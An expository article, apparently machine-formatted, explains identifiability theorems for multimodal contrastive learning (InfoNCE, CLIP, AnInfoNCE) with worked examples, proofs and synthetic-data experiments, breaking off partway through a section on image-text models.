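# What multimodal contrastive learning can recover: identifiability theorems and their tests on synthetic data

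## Hidden factors, paired data and what it means to recover them

Multimodal contrastive learning trains neural networks on paired observations of different kinds, most often images and their captions. Training pulls the vectors of a true pair together in a shared space and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Text-to-image generators soon began using its vectors.

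No one defines shape or colour for such a network. Whether its vectors still encode them in a form one can locate is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one. Since 2021 researchers have proved theorems on the mathematical part. They assume that a few hidden variables generated both the image and the caption, and they show which of those variables an optimally trained network recovers, and how distorted. They have also tested the theorems on synthetic data, where the experimenter chose the hidden variables and can compare them with the network's output.

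### A scene and its caption

Take a graphics program that renders one object on a table. Four numbers settle the picture: the object's shape (a dial that runs from cube to sphere), its position from left to right, its colour, and the strength of the lighting. Another program captions the scene. Its inputs are shape, position and colour plus a choice of phrasing, and its output is something like "a red cube on the left". All five variables are latent factors, that is, hidden variables that helped generate an observation. The unknown map from latent factors to an observation is the mixing function. Here there are two of them, the renderer $f_1$ and the captioner $f_2$:

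$$x_1 = f_1(\text{shape, position, colour, lighting}), \qquad x_2 = f_2(\text{shape, position, colour, phrasing}).$$

The term "mixing" fits because a single pixel can depend on all four factors at once. A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture consists of 12,288 numbers, all determined by those four factors. The theorems generally require that no two settings of the factors give the same observation, so that the factors could in principle be recovered from it. This is plausible for the renderer but an idealisation for the captioner, because "on the left" covers a range of positions.

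An encoder is a trained network that maps an observation to a vector, called its representation. The image encoder $g_1$ takes in pixels and the text encoder $g_2$ takes in words; neither has access to the factors. The theorems describe the composite map $h_1 = g_1 \circ f_1$, which maps the factors to an image and then to its representation. An experimenter who controls the renderer can change the position factor and observe how the representation changes, which isn't possible with photographs from the web.

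### The contrastive loss

The usual training loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a batch of $K$ pairs, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(g_1,g_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g_1(x_1^i),g_2(x_2^i))/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g_1(x_1^i),g_2(x_2^j))/\tau\}}\right].$$

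The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ among all $K$ captions in the batch. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, commonly by their dot product after scaling both to length one. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The negative logarithm is zero when the right caption has probability one and grows as that probability falls. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random batches.

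Suppose a batch holds three pairs, with these made-up similarities:

| | "red cube" | "blue sphere" | "red sphere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the red cube | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Image of the blue sphere | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Image of the red sphere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Dividing the red cube's row by $\tau = 0.5$ gives 1.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The exponentials are 4.95, 1.22 and 1.82, which sum to 8.00, so the right caption has probability 4.95/8.00 = 0.62 and the image contributes −log 0.62 = 0.48 to the loss. The blue sphere has probability 0.55 and contributes 0.60. The red sphere, which resembles both of the other captions, has probability 0.40 and contributes 0.91. The total is 1.99, compared with 3.30 for encoders that give every caption the same score. At $\tau = 0.1$ the same table gives a total of 0.44, and the red sphere accounts for 0.41 of it, because a low temperature concentrates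 the loss on images that closely resemble a wrong caption.

For images and text, researchers commonly run the test in both directions, picking a caption for each image and an image for each caption, and average the two results. In the example, the columns give 1.98, so averaging hardly changes the result.

What does a network look like that has driven this loss as low as it will go? An older answer treats InfoNCE as a bound on the mutual information between the two representations, but tighter bounds of that kind can produce worse representations, so the account cannot be the whole story. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, looked at the loss directly. They took a single encoder $f$ with outputs of length one and let the number $M$ of mismatched examples go to infinity. After subtracting $\log M$,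 the loss converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\right]\right],$$

where $(x,y)$ is a true pair and $x^-$ an unrelated observation. The left-hand term is smallest exactly when both members of every pair have the same representation; Wang and Isola call this alignment. The right-hand term is smallest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, provided that some encoder can achieve this. Alignment alone would be worthless, since an encoder that sends every input to one point is perfectly aligned. The spread term rules that solution out.

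The two terms can conflict. If the pairs come from randomly cropping and recolouring a finite stock of images, perfect alignment gives all versions of one image the same vector, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. The limit also only approximates the loss that people minimise, though the approximation seems good. On STL-10, a benchmark of small photographs, Wang and Isola trained encoders on simplified versions of the two terms and reached 81.15% accuracy with a linear classifier, slightly above the 80.46% of their best encoder trained on the contrastive loss alone. With sentence encoders, the simplified terms did worse than the contrastive loss, reaching 73.76% against 77.51% on classifying film reviews.

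Daunhawer and colleagues carry the idea over to two encoders. With $\tau = 1$ and the negative squared distance as the similarity, they approximate the two-way loss for large batches by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\left[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. This is the alignment-entropy objective. Their proofs concern its exact minimisers, while their experiments use the ordinary finite-batch loss.

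### What counts as recovery

A model is identifiable, in the strict statistical sense, if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. The probability of heads is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal it. A computer could simulate the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The problem is in the model, so neither more tosses nor a better algorithm can distinguish the two settings.

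A representation can't be expected to recover the latent factors exactly, so the theorems use a looser notion of recovery. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes this notion precise by specifying in advance which solutions count as equivalent. In the contrastive setting, identifiability means that every optimal solution agrees with the true latent factors up to a stated class of distortions. How much a theorem guarantees depends mostly on how large that class is. Three classes recur, and two factors are enough to show how they differ. Let position $p$ and colour $c$ each run from −1 to 1, and let the representation have two outputs, $u$ and $v$.

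Block recovery means that $(u,v)$ is an invertible function of $(p,c)$, possibly a strongly nonlinear one. For example, the representation could rotate each point $(p,c)$ about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, reaching half a turn at distance 1. The setting (0.5, 0) then maps to (0, 0.5), and (1, 0) maps to (−1, 0). As the object slides from left to right at constant middle colour, the representation traces an S-shaped spiral. The rotation can be undone, so no information about $p$ and $c$ is lost, and no other factor, such as lighting, affects the representation. But no weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ gives the position. Block recovery therefore doesn't determine where within the group each factor is encoded, or even whether it lies along a straight line.

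In linear recovery, the curvature is gone, and $(u,v)$ is a fixed matrix times $(p,c)$, possibly plus a constant. For example, if $u = 0.8p + 0.6c$ and $v = -0.6p + 0.8c$, each output still mixes the two factors, but $0.8u - 0.6v$ equals $p$ exactly. Someone with some labelled positions could find those weights by ordinary regression, but the representation alone is not enough, because every other pair of axes looks just as good. This example is a rotation, the strictest case of linear recovery, so it preserves distances between scenes. A general matrix would also stretch and skew the representation.

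With component-wise recovery, each output tracks one factor, for example $u = -2c$ and $v = p^3$. We still don't know which output belongs to which factor, its sign, or its scale or one-dimensional distortion. Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable because, as Gresele and colleagues point out, two independent sources stay independent when each is transformed separately, so independence cannot determine their scale or distortion.

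The classes do not nest perfectly. In the example just given, a linear readout of $v$ returns the cube of the position, not the position itself. Still, component-wise recovery generally requires the most assumptions. A footnote in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) lists data from several distributions, or sparsity, as typical additions to the assumptions needed for recovery up to an invertible map. In the contrastive case, more assumptions are needed because applying the same rotation to all image and caption vectors leaves every dot product in the table of similarities above, and hence the loss, unchanged. InfoNCE with the usual similarity therefore cannot by itself single out the axes. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves recovery up to a rotation or reflection under one set of assumptions.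 It proves recovery up to reordering and sign flips only when the differences within pairs follow a distribution without rotational symmetry and the loss matches that distribution.

Experimenters score all this with regressions (R²) or with correlations between factors and single outputs (MCC).

### Why single observations do not suffice

The pairs are essential. Statisticians had long tried to recover hidden factors from unpaired data with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA models an observation as $x = f(s)$, where the sources $s$ are statistically independent, and tries to invert $f$. In the standard example, the sources are the voices of several people in a room and the observations are recordings from several microphones. If $f$ is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA recovers the sources up to order and scale. It cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from each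 other, because independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

For nonlinear mixing, however, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions without limits on the mixing functions. The core of the argument is a recipe that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Georges Darmois in 1952 and that uses only percentiles.

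The brightness of a rendered picture's left half and the brightness of its right half can be converted into two independent variables that together determine the original measurements. The first, $y_1$, is the percentile of the left brightness among all pictures, which is uniform between 0 and 1 by construction. The second, $y_2$, is the percentile of the right brightness among only the pictures with the same left brightness. It is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of the left brightness, so knowing $y_1$ gives no information about $y_2$. Further measurements can be converted in the same way, by taking each one's percentile among the pictures that agree on all the measurements already converted.

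So any data that meet mild smoothness conditions can be written as a mixture of independent uniform sources. Yet $y_1$ is only the brightness of the left half on a new scale, which mixes shape, position, colour and lighting. Starting from the right half, or from any smooth combination of the two halves, gives a different set of "sources". Gresele and colleagues add that the construction works even when the true factors are dependent.

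Knowing the true distribution of each factor does not help to identify the factors. Suppose someone has found the correct factors, which are independent and uniform, and then converts each to the scale of a normal distribution, rotates the pair, and converts back. A scene at the 50th percentile of position and the 84th of colour has normal scores 0 and 1. A rotation of 45 degrees changes these to −0.71 and 0.71, or about the 24th and 76th percentiles. The new coordinates each mix position with colour, but their overall distribution is unchanged, so no test on the distribution of single pictures can distinguish the two descriptions.

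The result assumes independent draws of a single observation and an unrestricted mixing function, and later work changed these assumptions. The missing constraints can come from sources that develop over time, an extra observed variable that shifts the sources' distributions, limits on the mixing function, or a second observation of the same sources.

### What a second view adds

Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, study two views of the same independent sources, each produced by a different, arbitrary invertible mixing function. In their simplest case, the first view is noiseless, and noise disturbs each source separately before it is mixed into the second. They train a classifier to tell true pairs from pairs whose members come from different draws of the sources. Its score must have the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i(x_1), x_2)$, with one term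 for each output $h_i$ of the encoder. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, these outputs recover the sources component-wise.

An optimal classifier's score equals $\log p(x_1,x_2) - \log p(x_1)p(x_2)$, the log-ratio between how often two observations occur together and how often they would do so by chance. The mixing functions' local stretching of space cancels in this difference, and because the noise acts on each source separately, the score is a sum of terms that each contain one true source. The score is also a sum over the encoder's outputs. Differentiating with respect to any two outputs therefore gives an equation that must hold for every value of the second view. If the second view varies enough, these equations hold only when each source depends on a single output. The Darmois trick fails here because it yields a scrambled encoder whose outputs are independent within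 one view but do not satisfy all of these equations.

Gresele and colleagues call the "enough variety" condition sufficiently distinct views. For $D$ sources, there must be $2D$ values of the second view at which the vectors of slopes and curvatures of the log-density terms are linearly independent. Additive Gaussian noise fails this condition because its log-density has constant curvature, so for two sources it yields at most three independent vectors, while the theorem needs four. An exact copy of the first view adds no information, and if the two views determine each other completely, the log-ratio is not well defined. The method therefore needs noise, but when noise affects both views, the encoders recover the disturbed sources rather than the clean ones.

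A picture and its caption fit this setting only in part. The setting requires every source to affect both views, but no caption in the running example mentions the lighting. The classifier also learns the functions $\psi_i$ freely, while CLIP-style training always uses a dot product for the comparison. Theorems about image-text models had to account for both differences.

### A missing concept and a failed method

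Interpretability research tries to find human concepts in the internal vectors of trained networks. Suppose a researcher looks for position in an image encoder with a linear probe, a linear regression trained to read the concept off the representation, and finds nothing usable. The probe may have had too few examples. Training may have recovered position only as part of a block, mixed nonlinearly with colour, so that reading it off requires a nonlinear regression. Or the encoder may have discarded position altogether. These cases are hard to distinguish on web photographs, because nobody has the true factors to check against. Researchers can distinguish them on rendered scenes, where the factors are known, and if a theorem applies, they can know beforehand which outcome to expect.

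Apparent success needs the same check. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the estimated quantities of a model that is not identifiable, and the Darmois recipe supports their view. When a method extracts statistically independent features from images, those features may be shape and colour, or they may be quantities such as the brightness of the left half of the picture.

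## Why the contrastive loss can recover factors up to a rotation

Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 theorem covers a simpler case than images with captions. A single renderer $g$ produces both images in a pair, and a single encoder $f$ maps them to vectors. A pair might be two renderings of one object in slightly different hues and positions. Under the assumptions below, when the InfoNCE loss is at its minimum, the composite map $h = f \circ g$ from factors to representation is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a change of scale.

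### The assumptions

Collect the $N$ latent factors in a vector $z$. The theorem assumes that $z$ has length one, so that it is a point on the unit sphere, and that all points on the sphere are equally likely. The factors $\tilde z$ of the paired picture follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on $z$:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa z^{\top}\tilde z}}{C_p}.$$

This distribution is the sphere's counterpart of an isotropic normal distribution. Its density is highest at $z$ and falls off equally in every direction, at a rate set by the concentration $\kappa > 0$. At $\kappa = 1$ the density at $z$ is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the density at the opposite point of the sphere. At $\kappa = 10$ the ratio is $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, and on a circle the two members of a pair typically differ by about 19 degrees. The constant $C_p$ makes the total probability one, and it does not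 depend on $z$ because the sphere is rotationally symmetric.

The renderer can be arbitrarily nonlinear as long as it is injective, meaning that different factors always give different pictures. The theorem assumes much more about the factors and the pairs than about the renderer. It also assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to represent whatever map the optimum requires, and that the loss is averaged over unlimited data, with unlimited mismatched pictures for each true pair.

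### The proof

The proof starts from the limit of Wang and Isola, in which the loss minus $\log M$ becomes an alignment term plus a spread term. The spread term contains the average of $e^{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau}$ over unrelated pictures. Because the factors are uniform, this average equals an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area $|\mathcal Z|$. The two terms then combine into

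$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\left(\mathcal L-\log M\right)+\log|\mathcal Z| = \mathbb E\left[-\log q_h(\tilde z\mid z)\right],\qquad q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{h(\tilde z)^{\top}h(z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)},$$

where the average on the right runs over true pairs and $C_h(z)$ makes $q_h$ a probability density. Every encoder thus implies a prediction $q_h$ of where the partner of $z$ lies. The loss is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and this prediction, that is, the average negative log-probability that the prediction gives to the actual partner.

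A cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the truth. Some encoder achieves this, since $h(z)=\sqrt{\tau\kappa}\,z$ makes the two densities identical, and an injective renderer allows $f$ to produce that $h$. Every optimal encoder must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{e^{\kappa z^{\top}\tilde z}}{C_p}=\frac{e^{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}$$

for all $z$ and $\tilde z$. Zimmermann and colleagues let the outputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a learned scale factor can supply in practice. Setting $\tilde z = z$ then makes both exponents equal to $\kappa$, so the two constants agree and cancel. What remains is $h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\, z^{\top}\tilde z$. The encoder preserves all dot products up to a fixed factor. If the outputs must have length one, as in CLIP, an exact match requires $\tau = 1/\kappa$.

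We still need to show that a map of the sphere that preserves dot products is a rotation or reflection. After we divide $h$ by $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, it preserves them exactly. Let $e_1,\dots,e_N$ be the unit vectors along the factor axes. These are perpendicular, so their images $h(e_1),\dots,h(e_N)$ are also perpendicular unit vectors and form a new set of axes. The coordinate of $h(z)$ along the axis $h(e_i)$ is $h(z)^{\top}h(e_i)=z^{\top}e_i=z_i$. Hence $h(z)=\sum_i z_i\,h(e_i)$, so $h$ multiplies $z$ by a fixed matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

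Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by differentiating the preserved dot product, so they assume that $h$ is differentiable. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption in *The Loss Is Not Enough*.

Unlimited mismatched examples turn out to be unnecessary as well, as Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, show with an argument that they credit in part to earlier work. Because InfoNCE scores the choice of the true partner from a list of candidates, its optimal similarity is a log-ratio like the optimal classifier's score in the two-view method of Gresele and colleagues:

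$$u(z,\tilde z)=c(z)+\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(\tilde z\mid z)}{p_{\text{neg}}(\tilde z\mid z)},$$

where $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are the densities of true partners and mismatched examples, and $c$ is any function of $z$ alone. This holds for one mismatched example as well as for ten thousand, although the data as a whole must still be unlimited. If the mismatched examples are uniform, the denominator is constant, and the same condition on dot products follows.

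### The case of the circle

With $N = 2$ the sphere is a circle and $z$ is a single angle. Hue is a natural example, because the colour wheel closes on itself. Suppose everything else in the scene is fixed, and an optimal encoder sends hue $\theta$ to the angle $\varphi(\theta)$. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so

$$\cos(\varphi(\theta)-\varphi(\tilde\theta))=\cos(\theta-\tilde\theta).$$

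Let $a = \varphi(0)$. Setting $\tilde\theta = 0$ shows that $\varphi(\theta)$ is either $a+\theta$ or $a-\theta$. The sign must be the same for every hue, because if $\varphi(90°)=a+90°$, then setting $\tilde\theta = 90°$ gives $\sin(\varphi(\theta)-a)=\sin\theta$, which rules out the minus sign everywhere. So the encoder rotates the colour wheel by $a$ and may also flip it. Two labelled pictures, say a red one and a yellow one, are enough to tell whether it is flipped.

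By contrast, the encoder $\varphi(\theta)=\theta+\tfrac12\sin\theta$ distorts the wheel. It stretches the 30 degrees above red (hue 0) to 44 degrees and squeezes the 30 degrees above cyan (hue 180) to 16. True pairs differ by the same typical amount at every hue, so the encoder's implied prediction is too narrow around red and too wide around cyan. Both errors raise the loss.

An even spread is not enough either. An encoder that doubles every angle also covers the circle evenly, but it sends opposite hues to the same point, so it predicts cyan partners for red objects as often as red ones. At $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the cross-entropy is 0.29 for any rotation or reflection, 1.68 for the doubling encoder and 1.84 for an encoder that maps every picture to the same vector.

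### Boxes, distances and axes

Position and lighting strength are not circular. For such factors, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a second version in which $z$ is uniform on a convex body, a bounded region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A box in which every factor runs from −1 to 1 is an example. The pair distribution is now

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\,\delta(z,\tilde z)}}{C_p(z)},$$

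where $\delta$ is a distance derived from a norm, or a suitable function of one, such as its square. The loss uses $-\delta(f(x),f(\tilde x))/\tau$ in place of the dot product.

Matching the two distributions shows that $h$ preserves distances up to a constant factor. Mankiewicz proved in 1972 that a distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another must be affine, so $h(z)$ is a matrix times $z$ plus a constant.

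The choice of distance determines how much freedom the matrix has. The $L^p$ distance between two points is $\left(\sum_i|z_i-\tilde z_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. For $p = 1$ it adds up the absolute differences, and for $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Take two scenes that differ by 1 in position and not at all in colour, and an encoder that rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The representations then differ by 0.71 in each of the two outputs:

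| | True distance | Distance after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| $p=2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $p=3$ | 1 | 0.89 |

For every $p \geq 1$ other than 2, such as $p=1$ or $p=3$, the only matrices that preserve $L^p$ distances are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. An encoder rotated in any other way no longer matches the pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues thus obtain component-wise recovery, up to order, sign and scale. At $p=2$ all rotations preserve distance, so the loss is the same whether a coordinate of the encoder represents position or a diagonal mixture of position and colour.

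The same difference appears in how the factors change within a pair. At $p=1$, each factor changes independently according to a Laplace distribution, and a change of a given straight-line length is more likely along one factor's axis than along a diagonal. With the cubed $L^3$ distance, diagonal changes are more likely. Either pattern makes the axes distinguishable from other directions. With the squared $L^2$ distance, the changes are normally distributed and equally likely in all directions, so the axes can't be distinguished. Linear ICA fails on a round Gaussian cloud for the same reason.

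However, one has to know the right distance in advance. The overview *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) stresses that a contrastive loss identifies only the generative model it was designed for.

The shape of the space can also fix the axes. A cube turned by 45 degrees no longer fits its old outline, so if the outputs must fill the same cube as the factors, they can differ from the factors only by the cube's own symmetries, even at $p=2$. Zimmermann and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with normally distributed pairs, where a box-shaped output space fixed the axes and an unbounded one did not. The usual CLIP set-up fixes the axes in neither way. Its outputs lie on a sphere, which any rotation leaves unchanged, and its dot product corresponds to $p=2$ because the squared straight-line distance on the sphere is 2 minus twice the dot product.

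### Factors that change by different amounts

Both versions require uniform factors and pairs that match the loss, and real data are unlikely to meet either condition. Nobody knows the distribution of hues and positions in web photographs. If mismatched examples are not uniform, the optimal similarity contains an extra term $-\log p_{\text{neg}}(\tilde z)$ that a dot product generally cannot reproduce. The partners may also follow a different distribution from the original data. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that the two distributions match, since nothing in the way people make pairs ensures this. For example, random crops produce close-ups that the original collection may rarely contain.

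Rusak and colleagues concentrate on the assumption that all factors change equally within a pair. Practitioners usually make pairs by augmentation, that is, by altering one photograph at random in two ways. Cropping to a small region changes some factors drastically. Blurring changes sharpness moderately, and what kind of object the picture shows should not change at all. Rusak and colleagues therefore give each factor its own weight:

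$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(z_i^+-z_i)^2\Big).$$

A large weight $\lambda_i$ means factor $i$ hardly changes between the two members of a pair. Factors with very large weights therefore behave almost like content, and those with small weights like style. If all weights equal $\lambda$, the conditional distribution is von Mises-Fisher with $\kappa = 2\lambda$.

The AnInfoNCE loss (for "anisotropic InfoNCE") uses the similarity $-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\,(f_i(x^+)-f_i(x))^2$ and learns the weights $\hat\lambda_i$ together with the encoder. At the optimum, the learned weights equal the true ones up to order, and $h$ is a rotation or reflection that mixes only factors of equal weight. If no two factors have the same weight, the encoder recovers each factor separately, up to order and sign. Unequal changes in the factors violate the assumptions of the 2021 theorem, but they make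 it possible to recover more when the loss allows for them.

To prove this, Rusak and colleagues insert the new distribution into the formula for the optimal similarity and obtain

$$\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\,(h_i(\tilde z)-h_i(z))^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\tilde z_i-z_i)^2.$$

Stretching each axis by the square root of its weight turns this condition into ordinary distance preservation, so $h$ is again affine. Since $h$ also maps the unit sphere to itself, it is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Comparing the weights on both sides shows that, once the outputs are in the right order, each matrix entry $O_{ij}$ satisfies $O_{ij}(\lambda_j-\lambda_i)=0$, so an entry that mixes two factors can be nonzero only if their weights are equal.

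If position has weight 5 and hue has weight 25, and we ignore the curvature of the sphere, the differences within pairs have variances of 0.1 and 0.02 and are uncorrelated. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the differences in the two outputs each have a variance of 0.06, and their correlation is 0.67. AnInfoNCE has one weight per output and cannot represent a correlation, so the rotated encoder has a higher loss. With equal weights, the rotation would create no correlation, so the loss could not determine the axes.

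The result extends to training one encoder on several augmentation schemes at once, with separate learned weights for each scheme. It is then enough for each pair of factors to change by different amounts under at least one scheme. Rusak and colleagues doubt whether anyone could design such a set of augmentations in practice. They also cover hard negatives, which are mismatched examples chosen to resemble the original. If these cluster around the original with weights $\lambda_i^-$, the loss recovers the differences $\lambda_i-\lambda_i^-$, provided these are positive.

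### AnInfoNCE in experiments

Rusak and colleagues first used ten simulated factors, mixed by a random invertible network. Five factors had weight 5, and the weight of the other five varied between runs. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups, whereas ordinary InfoNCE did not recover the more changeable group, with linear R² scores near zero.

They then replaced the random network with the decoder of a generative model trained on handwritten digits, so that the observations looked like digits but the factors were still known. With ten different weights between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE reached a linear R² of 99.7%, against 77.4% for InfoNCE. With weights between 5 and 200, the scores were 99.6% and 76.3%. The learned weights were close to the true ones, except where the true weights exceeded about 100. For ten different weights, the theorem predicts that each factor has its own output. A linear R² does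 not measure this, so the scores test only part of the prediction. The close match of most weights is indirect evidence for the rest.

Such scores can't be computed for real photographs, so Rusak and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the augmentations (grayscale, brightness, contrast, hue and saturation) from the representation, where chance accuracy was 50%. They compared this accuracy with the accuracy of predicting the object's class. These networks usually have a small extra network, the projection head, between the main encoder and the loss. Practitioners discard the head after training, but the theorem applies to its outputs.

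| Data and layer | Loss | Class accuracy | Augmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before the head | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, before the head | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, after the head | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 53.0% |
| | AnInfoNCE | 26.7% | 57.1% |

AnInfoNCE keeps more information about the changeable factors, but classification gets worse. On ImageNet this is a poor trade-off, especially after the head, where class accuracy falls by 31 points and augmentation accuracy rises by only four.

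To find the cause of the trade-off, Rusak and colleagues tested both losses on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes with seven object classes and ten known factors. When they made pairs by changing the true factors directly, both losses gave perfect class accuracy, and AnInfoNCE raised the nonlinear R² from 0.24 to 0.94. When they made pairs with augmentations, AnInfoNCE raised the R² from 0.51 to 0.65, but class accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. They conclude that augmentations are the main cause.

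In the same experiment, AnInfoNCE reached a linear R² of only 0.38, even with pairs made from the true factors. The theorem predicts a linear relation, but the encoder seems to have learned a strongly nonlinear one, closer to block recovery than to a rotation. One possible reason is that the theorem assumes the factors lie on a sphere, and the factors of a rendered scene do not.

Augmentations also fail to match the assumed pair distribution. When Rusak and colleagues mapped augmented digits back to latent factors, the factors of a digit's augmented partners were not normally distributed, and their distribution sometimes had two peaks. Using one augmentation at a time removed the trade-off for the rendered scenes. With colour changes alone, AnInfoNCE improved class accuracy from 90% to 98% and the linear R² from 0.22 to 0.56. This does not solve the problem for photographs, because training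 with colour changes alone cut class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 48.6%.

Small batches also limit recovery. In the simulations, recovery got worse as the number of factors or their weights grew, and larger batches counteracted this. Rusak and colleagues extrapolate to the 512 to 2,048 output dimensions common for photographs and expect that good recovery would need extremely large batches, even if every other assumption held. This is consistent with the result that any number of mismatched examples will do, because that result concerns the optimum for unlimited data, which a training run with small batches may not get near.

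### Pairs that never change a factor

In the anisotropic model, a factor may change very little within a pair, but every change remains possible. Zaliaduonis and colleagues study pairs for which some changes never occur. If a region of the latent space has positive probability overall, their diversity condition requires the partner of almost every $z$ to have a positive probability of falling in it. The von Mises-Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere, but pairs that always share the value of some factor do not.

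An encoder can lower the loss by discarding information about $z$. Suppose $z$ is a uniformly random point on a sphere, and its partner has the same latitude and a random longitude. At $\tau = 1$, every rotation or reflection gives a limiting loss of −0.17, after subtracting $\log M$. Another encoder ignores longitude and wraps latitude, from south pole to north pole, once around a circle, spreading the points evenly. It gives both members of every pair the same vector, and its loss is lower, at −0.76. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove in general that when the diversity condition fails, distorting maps can reach a strictly lower loss than any rotation.

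They also derive a corrected loss that accounts for the missing changes. Rotations are among its optimal solutions, but other maps can be equally good. Which solution the encoder learns then depends on its architecture. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with architecture mattering more when the pairs are less diverse.

Meeting the condition is not enough for ordinary InfoNCE to recover all the factors. The anisotropic pairs of Rusak and colleagues meet it, but InfoNCE still lost the changeable factors. It is doubtful that image-caption pairs meet the condition, since in the running example the picture and its caption always share the same shape, position and colour.

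## Extending rotation-level recovery to images and text

A caption may not match its picture exactly on the factors they share. Someone who writes "a red cube on the left" has only a rough position in mind, while the renderer uses an exact coordinate. *Beyond DAGs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by giving the image a vector of factors $z_x$ and the text its own vector $z_t$. The two vectors are usually close but can differ by any amount, so the model meets the diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues by assumption.

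### Two coupled vectors

The image is $x = g_x(z_x, m_x)$ and the text is $t = g_t(z_t, m_t)$. In the running example, $z_x$ holds the shape, position and colour of the rendered object, and $z_t$ holds the shape, position and colour that the caption describes. The modality-specific factors $m_x$ and $m_t$ include lighting and phrasing, respectively. The undirected edge between $z_x$ and $z_t$ means that they are statistically dependent, but the model does not specify which one causes the other.

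Earlier models of such data mostly used a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Liu and colleagues object that no single DAG fits a large web collection. When an annotator captions a photograph, the image's content determines the text's content. When someone types a prompt into an image generator, the text influences the image. A common topic, such as sports, can also shape both a photograph and the text beside it. CLIP's training data may well include all of these cases.

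This is a fair description of the data, but it has limited relevance to the theorems. A contrastive loss depends only on how often images and texts occur together, so two causal models with the same joint distribution have the same optimal encoders. The mixture causes a different problem, which Liu and colleagues do not discuss. Their theorem on the sphere uses a single concentration $\kappa$ for all pairs. If careful captions follow their images with $\kappa = 10$ and loosely related web texts follow theirs with $\kappa = 1$, the log-density of the mixture is no longer a linear function of $z_x^{\top}z_t$, and encoders with as many outputs as factors cannot match it exactly.

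### The theorem and its corollaries

On the sphere, Liu and colleagues make the same assumptions as Zimmermann's theorem, but pair each image with a text instead of a second image. They assume that $z_x$ is uniform and that $z_t$ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on $z_x$ with concentration $\kappa$. Both mixing functions are invertible and differentiable. They state no further assumptions about $m_x$ and $m_t$, although in their proof they treat each as independent of all variables in the other modality.

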